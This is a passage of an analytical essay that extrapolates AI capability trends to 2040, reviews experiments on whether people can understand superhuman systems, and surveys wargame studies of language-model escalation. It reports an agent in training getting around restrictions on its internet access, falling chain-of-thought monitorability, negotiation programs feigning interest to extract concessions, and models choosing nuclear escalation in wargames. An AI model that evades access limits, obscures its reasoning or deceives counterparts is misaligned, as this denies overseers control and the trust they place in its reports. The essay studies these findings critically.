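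Forecasts also depend on which shape of curve the forecaster chooses. Kurzweil holds that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so his line bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where ordinary exponential growth is straight. The two curves can look alike over a few decades of noisy data but give very different dates when extended. What the graph measures can also change over time. An updated version of his graph covers about 120 years, and its latest seven points are all Nvidia graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once. A graph restricted to general-purpose processors might have a different slope. Even a perfect forecast of computing power per dollar would cover only hardware, and predicting intelligence from it would require a further assumption.

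### METR's time horizons

Current forecasters prefer to plot what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known series, METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve for each system, relating its chance of success to the time people needed. A system's 50 per cent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

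The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a system can work alone, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

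The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. These three figures come from the same set of measurements, so moving the starting year from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the estimated pace.

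There was a good argument that the faster rate would not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in the older estimate. It attributed the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures on practice tasks. Companies had been quickly moving computing power into this training, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training took up a sizable share of spending.

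That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is again tenfold a year. Even short extrapolations have underestimated this pace. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and the working week reported in November is already at the top of the forecast's range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

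The highest values are the least reliable. In May METR added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In the January version, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also mostly estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

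A steady doubling time does not have to mean steady progress in the underlying ability, because the time scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

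### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by scores on nearly 40 benchmarks rather than in units of human time. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the early data are very uncertain. It later found a rise of 14 points a year starting from September 2024, when the first models that reason through a problem before answering appeared.

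Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November, above the trend and five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but they call it just one data point.

This index rises in a straight line while METR's horizon rises exponentially, but the two trends are compatible. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the scale. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure.

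If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach about 370 at the end of 2040. The rise from today would be ten times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But no score on the index corresponds to human-level ability, let alone the ability to run a military campaign, so nobody knows what a model scoring 370 could do.

### Running the horizon to 2040

Time horizons are at least measured in hours, a unit that people understand. The table starts at 16 hours in May 2026, the limit of METR's reliable range, and extrapolates from there over the 175 months to the end of 2040. A working year is 2,000 hours, and a forty-year career is 80,000.

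| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon passes a working year | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2028 |
| Horizon passes a forty-year career | Mid-2033 | Mid-2030 |
| Doublings by the end of 2040 | 25 | About 44 |
| Horizon at the end of 2040 | About 270,000 working years | About 120 billion working years |

The task length in the last row can be calculated, but it has no real meaning. METR defines a task's length by the time a person takes to do it, and a career lasts about 80,000 hours, so no one could be timed on a longer task. Adding people doesn't help, because a long task has to be a single piece of work that people can't easily split up. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A task of 120 billion working years would occupy everyone alive for more than a decade, and it is hard to say what such a task could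 be.

The row for a working year is more useful, and its dates depend little on the details. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 gives dates between the summer of 2028 and early 2030. From the original starting point, the horizon would pass a working year by the end of 2040 even if it doubled only every 25 months. A forecast about 2040 therefore hardly depends on whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven. It depends far more on whether the trend continues at anything like this pace, and on whether success on METR's tasks carries over to other work.

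METR's data can't show how long growth will last. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR hasn't fitted a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because it has seen no slowing. It points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A quantity following such a curve is still growing at 90 per cent of its original rate when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The ceiling is then only a little over three doublings away, and forecasters would have had almost no warning of it.

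### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. METR found that time horizons in these domains showed similar exponential growth but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

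Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI agents can reliably complete only much shorter tasks in the companies' own work than in benchmark tests. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 to estimate the task length at which their agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer.

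The gap is smaller at lower success rates but still wide. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, gives a success rate of 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. In METR's tests, roughly the same success rate corresponds to tasks about a week long.

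A constant gap would delay the extrapolation by only about three years at the slower rate, because a factor of 41 is between five and six doublings. Slower growth would matter much more, and Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. To get from 16 minutes to a working year by the end of 2040, the horizon on real work would have to double about every 13 months. Five months of data from one company are too few to show whether it will. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the progress.

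AI models show the same weakness on work that depends on judgement, as planning a military campaign does. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its index.

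### What could bend the curves

Progress could accelerate beyond these trends. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times, and reports its estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in research, the feedback that Good predicted. METR acknowledged that progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within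 a year".

Over fourteen years, though, chips and electricity are likely to restrain growth. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2040, the world would add about 370,000 times as much capacity each quarter as it does now. Even if chips by then did 1,000 times as much work per unit of electricity, each quarter's new machines would need about 370 times as much power as today's additions. This trend will almost certainly slow long before 2040.

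Companies are looking for ways around the limits on land and power. In November the US communications regulator authorized SpaceX to fly up to a million solar-powered computing satellites by 2040 (Linford, 2026, *SpaceX's FCC approval clears AI computing for orbit*). The licence is not evidence that anyone can build them at a reasonable cost. Opposition to data centres on Earth is growing. Voters backed limits on them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that month, according to Heffernan (2026) in *The Week Ahead on Wall Street*, an investment commentary that nevertheless recommends buying AI shares.

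A slowdown in chips would slow growth in AI capability by a smaller amount. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. Those savings might shrink, though, if developers had fewer new chips for experiments.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, which saw the internal data, is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. These findings are hard to reconcile while the evidence is secret. If Imas and Garicano are right, part of the recent pace depends on budgets that cannot keep growing at the same rate for fourteen years.

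Programming and mathematics have plenty of tasks with answers that a computer can check, but other fields have few, so a shortage of training data could slow progress in those fields while METR's software horizon kept climbing. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress in the next twelve months, but it said it had no confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during its stay at Anthropic.

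Developers can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did in 2026. *Path to Astra*, which the company published in September, describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Later in September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

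These pauses had little effect on the trends. Anthropic set its record on the Epoch index on 9 November, and by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same score, as Zvi reports in his newsletter *AI #195*. Two weeks is about a tenth of a doubling at the four-month rate. Even if progress stopped completely for five years and then resumed at the slower rate, there would be time for 16 doublings before the end of 2040, and only seven are needed to reach a working year. A slowdown would have to be lasting and cover all the leading developers to make much difference to a forecast for 2040.

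Lasting restraint would need an agreed measure of how fast AI is advancing. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in its models before it trains them for particular uses. In a defence journal article, *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*, Gettel (2026) names competition between companies and rivalry between states as the main obstacles to slowing down. He declines to give a date for human-level AI, which seems sensible because the outcome depends so heavily on political decisions.

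### Capability, understanding and delegation

If the trends do continue and AI systems can do any year-long project a skilled person can by 2040, that would strongly support the claim that machines will surpass people, but it would not show that people had stopped understanding them. METR records whether a task succeeded and Epoch AI combines test scores, so a system could do equally well on both measures whether or not its makers could explain how it works. Better tools might even make a more capable system easier to understand than its predecessors.

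The trends are also weak evidence about how much armed forces will delegate to machines, because that depends on law, trust, what the enemy does and who takes the blame for mistakes, none of which follows a regular doubling trend.

In the earlier illustration, each of the three developments had an independent 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040, which gave a 22 per cent chance of all three. Even if extrapolation showed that machines were certain to be superior by then, that figure would rise only to 36 per cent. To extrapolate the other two developments, a forecaster would need separate data over time for each, such as the share of a model's decisions that its developers can correctly explain, or the share of strikes that no person individually approved.

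## Experiments on whether people can understand advanced AI

Experiments can show how much people are able to learn about a machine that outperforms them. The most useful ones study board game programs, which have been far stronger than people for years, and language models, whose internal computations researchers can examine directly. Zweibelson instead relies on two anecdotes, both of which have ordinary explanations.

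### Two stories about machines and language

Zweibelson heard one of the stories from Adam Cutler of IBM, who was speaking to military leaders at US Space Command. Cutler said that two chatbots at Facebook quickly developed their own language, and that the programmers shut them down because they had lost control of the chatbots and couldn't understand them. Zweibelson adds that the story "might be overblown".

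For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people bargained over a few books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth, and neither scored anything if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a program to imitate these conversations, then let it practise against a second program, with its score in each deal as the reward. When they let both programs change during practice, the messages drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the deal, so it did not favour good English.

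The researchers prevented the drift by keeping the second program fixed and making the first return to imitating people after every four rounds of reward training. Newspaper transcripts from that summer show the programs repeating ordinary English words, such as "to me", over and over. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected at the time that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI. The team may not have been able to read every message, but they knew why the drift happened.

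The anecdote leaves out that some of the programs in the same experiment pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had designed this tactic, but the researchers recognized it when they read the conversations.

Zweibelson's other story, given as an example of an effect with no apparent cause, is of an AI "speaking in a new foreign language that it was never programmed to do". The most likely source is an April 2023 broadcast of the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which reported that a Google system had learned Bengali without any training in it. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM, its language model, listed Bengali among the languages in the training text. If that broadcast is the source, the cause was that the model had processed Bengali text. Nobody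 programs a language model to speak English either. Google's narrower claim, that the model needed very little prompting to translate Bengali, is still of some interest because Bengali made up only a tiny part of the training text.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a much better test. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found that they could recover many human chess concepts from its internal numbers, which suggests that its way of playing is not wholly alien. But they mostly looked for concepts that people already had names for, so they could easily have missed ideas that people lacked.

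Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the missing ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations, and its network turns each position into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers assumed that if AlphaZero prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, a fixed set of weights on the activations should reveal it. In simplified form, they looked for a set of weights v that satisfies this condition:

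minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t steps along the chosen continuation and along a rejected one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, and it must be at least as high along the chosen continuation as along the rejected one. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in v, and keeping it small makes the concept depend on only a few of the network's activations.

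This search produces many candidate concepts, some familiar and some that apply to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then handled new positions of the same kind better. This test of teachability eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than patterns from human games. That left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

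The researchers also looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain ideas missing from human games. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced about 5 per cent more independent patterns than grandmasters' games (8,269 against 7,857). The difference may reflect such ideas, but the network learned from AlphaZero's own games, so it might represent those games in more detail.

Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then took part in a teaching experiment. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thanked them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint of the same study. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied the continuations AlphaZero preferred, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. An answer counted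 as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25 per cent) | 24 of 51 (47 per cent) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far the average might be off by chance) of 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for these results, so the gain is less certain than reported.

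The experiment also had no comparison group of players. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they checked that random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. They did not run the same check on the grandmasters, who may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves in general. The researchers accept this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right given that it covered only four people and 13 concepts.

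One puzzle shows what the players were learning. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, so White can later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose the game. The grandmaster had missed the idea but explained its merits clearly after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

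Some of the failures had little to do with comprehension. In their notes on the final puzzles, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that familiar strategies still influenced them. In one puzzle, a player rejected a pawn advance because Black could try to keep a material advantage, whereas AlphaZero prioritized space over material.

The players learned to use the concepts, but nobody fully defined any of them. The researchers could only roughly describe one, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and they warn that such labels oversimplify. People learn much of chess this way, by seeing examples until they can recognize new ones. This is real knowledge, but it may not be enough for someone who has to justify a decision to others.

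The study also doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers had already selected concepts that another network could learn, and their method finds only concepts that a weighted sum can detect. They discarded 97.6 per cent of concepts at the teachability stage without trying to teach them to people, so those concepts aren't evidence that some ideas are beyond human reach.

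### What Go players learned

The game of Go provides less direct evidence, but from many more people. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with play that seemed to break long-standing traditions. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose its most famous move, the 37th of the second game. Programs of similar strength became publicly available in 2017, and people's moves have since become much more like theirs.

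Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that decisions improved after such programs appeared and players tried more moves nobody had recorded before. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on how AI has changed elite play, cites another study, by Choi and colleagues, for the size of the improvement. The quality of decisions was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

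These players might have been improving for some other reason, so Shin and colleagues looked at professional players serving in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs. The players in the army did not improve significantly, while those with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although soldiers may have had less time to practise.

It is less clear how much of the improvement reflects understanding. Because a program judged the moves, a player who memorized a program's openings would have scored better without knowing why they worked. The finding about new moves doesn't rule this out, since a move can be new to human play and still be copied from a computer. Players probably copied some moves and worked out the reasons for others.

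Even after years of study, people still play far below the programs' level. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest rating any person has reached at no more than 3,900, and the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,185. Under the usual rating formula, a gap of 1,285 points means odds of about 1,600 to 1 against the person. A player can therefore learn a lot from a program and still be unable to tell, during a game, whether its next move is a mistake.

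### What is special about board games

The results from chess and Go refute the claim that people can never understand the ideas of a machine more capable than they are. They don't show how well people would understand such machines outside games, where learning from a machine is much harder.

A chess player can set up the same position repeatedly, change one move and let a program work out the consequences. Both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone knows that the program is trying to win. Grandmasters also share many ideas from previous generations. Military planners have none of these advantages to the same degree. A strange plan from an AI system might be brilliant, or it might be based on a faulty report.

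Schut and colleagues also chose unusual participants. The players, who included a former world champion, ranked in the top 0.004 per cent in the world and had considerable time to spend on each puzzle. The same method may not work for an ordinary officer on a night shift, who would have less skill and less time.

Some of AlphaZero's strange play also has simple causes. Schut and colleagues point out that it trained by playing itself, so it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. People often choose a slightly worse move that is more likely to confuse a human opponent, or simplify a winning position to reduce the risk of a blunder. AlphaZero doesn't get tired, and nothing in its training rewarded it for winning quickly. These facts make its slow, complicated plans less mysterious, even if the details remain hard to follow. Knowing how a system was trained and what it was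 rewarded for can explain a good deal of its behavior without access to its internal workings.

### Looking inside a language model

Language models are harder to study than chess programs because no game score shows whether an answer is good, and their activations can represent almost anything that people write about. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the concepts that a model can put into words and introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts.

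To see how this works, start with a model that has read some text. Each of its layers has turned the text into activations, which feed into the next layer. A researcher picks a layer and calculates how a tiny change in each activation would alter the words that the model goes on to produce. In mathematics, a table of such effects is called a Jacobian. An activation may affect the output differently from one sentence to the next, so the researcher averages the tables over many texts, which leaves the effects that are consistent:

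J = average over many contexts of ∂(output) / ∂(activation)

Applying J to the activations in a new case gives each possible word a score. High-scoring words indicate concepts the model is ready to express, even if they never appear in its output.

Suppose someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. If "spider" scores highly in a middle layer before the model answers "eight", the model has probably identified the animal as a step towards the answer. But a concept can be present in the activations without influencing the answer, so the researcher also has to intervene, for example by replacing the activations for "spider" with those for "ant" and checking whether the answer changes to "six". In a related test on AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues strengthened the activations associated with a known chess concept, and the program became better at puzzles that required it.

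Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can report, reason with and flexibly use the concepts visible through the lens, while most of its processing remains automatic and inaccessible. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that a small amount of information in the brain becomes available for deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the model to a person who can describe a shopping plan but not the brain activity that controls breathing and posture.

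*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) is a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory. They wrote it at Anthropic's invitation, according to the company's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They discussed the Anthropic paper with one of its co-authors in May and June, while the team was still revising it, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement subjected the paper to expert criticism, but they did not independently repeat the experiments. The lens could be a useful way to read a model's reasoning whether or not the model is conscious, so the question in their title can stay open.

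The lens translates activations into words that the model could output, so it works best on concepts for which people already have words. If a model had developed a concept that no human language expresses, the lens might show loosely related words or nothing clear at all. The chess method doesn't have this limit, because it communicates a concept through examples, but it needs many good and bad continuations to compare.

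There is no agreed way to measure how much of a model's behaviour tools like these explain. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic's researchers in 2025, gives a rough indication. It reports that an earlier method, which traces a path through a model from a question to its answer, gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they explained only part of what happened inside the model. The tools have improved since, but the Jacobian lens also misses most of the processing.

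### Reading what models write as they reason

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it without special tools. Monitorability is how well a person or another program can detect what a model is doing by reading that text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argued that the text gives developers a valuable but fragile way to spot trouble. On a difficult problem, a model uses the text as working memory, so at least some of its planning has to appear there.

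Korbak and colleagues called the ability to monitor a model by reading its reasoning fragile because ordinary changes in training could destroy it. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing keeps its reasoning readable, which is essentially the problem Lewis and colleagues ran into with their bargaining programs. Penalizing reasoning that looks bad may make the text look better without changing the behaviour. New designs could also do more of the reasoning in activations, which would leave less to read. Even a clear explanation may omit what led to the answer.

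In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A result from one model doesn't establish a trend, and a company's measurement of its own product needs outside confirmation, though OpenAI had little commercial reason to invent this result. The finding is relevant to forecasts that assume people will understand AI systems better as research advances. Interpretability tools can improve while models become harder to understand in other ways, so overall understanding could rise or fall.

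### Checking a proof and understanding it

Written reasoning lets people look for errors in how a model reached its answer. In mathematics, they can sometimes check the answer without following the reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

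People can trust a proof that passes this check before anyone can explain it, but Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. For example, a manuscript might present a result about all fluids, while its formal version defines "fluid" so narrowly that only completely still water qualifies. Lean would accept a valid proof of that trivial statement. A mathematician would have to read the definitions to notice the problem, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

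Understanding a proof involves more than knowing that it is correct. Mathematicians also want to know which assumption is crucial and whether the method would solve other problems. Some proofs left these questions unanswered long before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases. Other mathematicians later confirmed the theorem with a proof checker, but many still complain that the proof gives little sense of why it is true.

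The number of manuscripts creates a separate difficulty. If a specialist took a month to understand each one, all 722 would take one person about 60 years. Most could go unread for a long time, so a machine can get ahead of human understanding even if people are able to understand everything it writes.

### The results under the four senses of incomprehensibility

The experiments tell us much more about some of the four meanings of "beyond understanding" than about others. They offer almost no reassurance about machines that are too fast to follow, because the grandmasters worked without the time pressure of a game and Go players study with programs between matches. If anything, the rating gap in Go and the backlog of manuscripts suggest that people can learn from a machine afterwards and still fail to keep up with it.

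The results give mixed support to the prediction that machines will be too complex to trace. Researchers can now identify some of the concepts a language model uses and test whether they affect its answers, so these systems aren't completely opaque. But most of the processing remains unexplained, and the fall in monitorability shows that progress isn't guaranteed.

The chess experiment is the best evidence about machines with unfamiliar concepts, and it is moderately encouraging. Top players apparently learned some ideas they had not found themselves, from a handful of examples each. Nobody has shown the same for ideas about strategy or politics, where a learner could not easily check whether the lesson was right.

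No experiment has found a concept that human minds can never grasp, and it is hard to see how one could. Successfully teaching people an idea proves that humans can understand it. But if a group of experts fails to learn it, the teaching may have been poor or the time too short, and another group might succeed with better examples.

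## Experiments on AI in wargames, persuasion and cyber attack

Other experiments bear on the claim that machines will do most of the deciding and fighting. Researchers have tested AI systems on three tasks involved in conflict: choosing moves in a crisis, changing people's minds, and breaking into computer networks. The persuasion experiments are the most rigorous. Headlines about the wargames are more alarming than the experiments' designs can support.

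### Early wargames

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models control eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. In each simulation, the same model controlled all eight nations. Each day it chose from 27 actions for each nation, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (an invasion, a cyber attack and a neutral situation) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

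They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with non-nuclear violence at 28. Every model escalated at the start, and no model's score fell significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated most, and its average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the actions taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 per cent of those taken by an unfinished version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. That version gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one strike.

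The simulations had no human players, so they can't show whether people would have escalated less. Even the neutral scenario contained some rivalry, because the researchers had given some nations conflicting goals. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and the models they used are now obsolete. But the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 still suggests that a language model's readiness to escalate depends heavily on its training.

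### Models compared with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human players with language models in the same wargame. The human players were 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds, divided into 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then decided how to respond after it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the game 80 times, simulating a team of six people.

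GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. But this count treats all actions as equally important, and GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels.

Small changes to the setup had large effects. When the researchers added that the president's priorities were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to open fire. The models also became more aggressive when they had to write out a discussion among the team members before choosing, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level and took GPT-4o above it. Whether the models were more aggressive than the experts therefore depended on the model and on how the researchers asked, though later summaries often report simply that they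 were.

Other changes that should have mattered had no significant effect on the models' choices, including whether the researchers described the team members as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". The simulated discussions were also unrealistically polite, with hardly any disagreement. A military staff would have learned very little from these models about how a particular opponent would react.

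### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more demanding wargame with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced their intended action but could take a different one. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns in total.

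Ninety-five per cent of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use. This figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because it covers every option at or above that level, and two of the higher options are threats. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and a rule simulating accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into full war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

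GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from the forward deployment of nuclear weapons to between threatening cities and a final nuclear warning. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. That seems right, but the cause of the change is less certain, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, including one about an imminent nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the storyline can't be fully separated.

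The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. Players were told in one scenario that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A model's refusal to make concessions may therefore reflect a correct interpretation of these rules.

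Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same conditions, so the conditions can't have dictated the results. This is a good argument that the models differ from one another, but not that they are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons, because no people played the game. Payne compares the models with the record since 1945, when leaders faced real consequences and could end a crisis without losing a game.

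### Playing a game and giving advice

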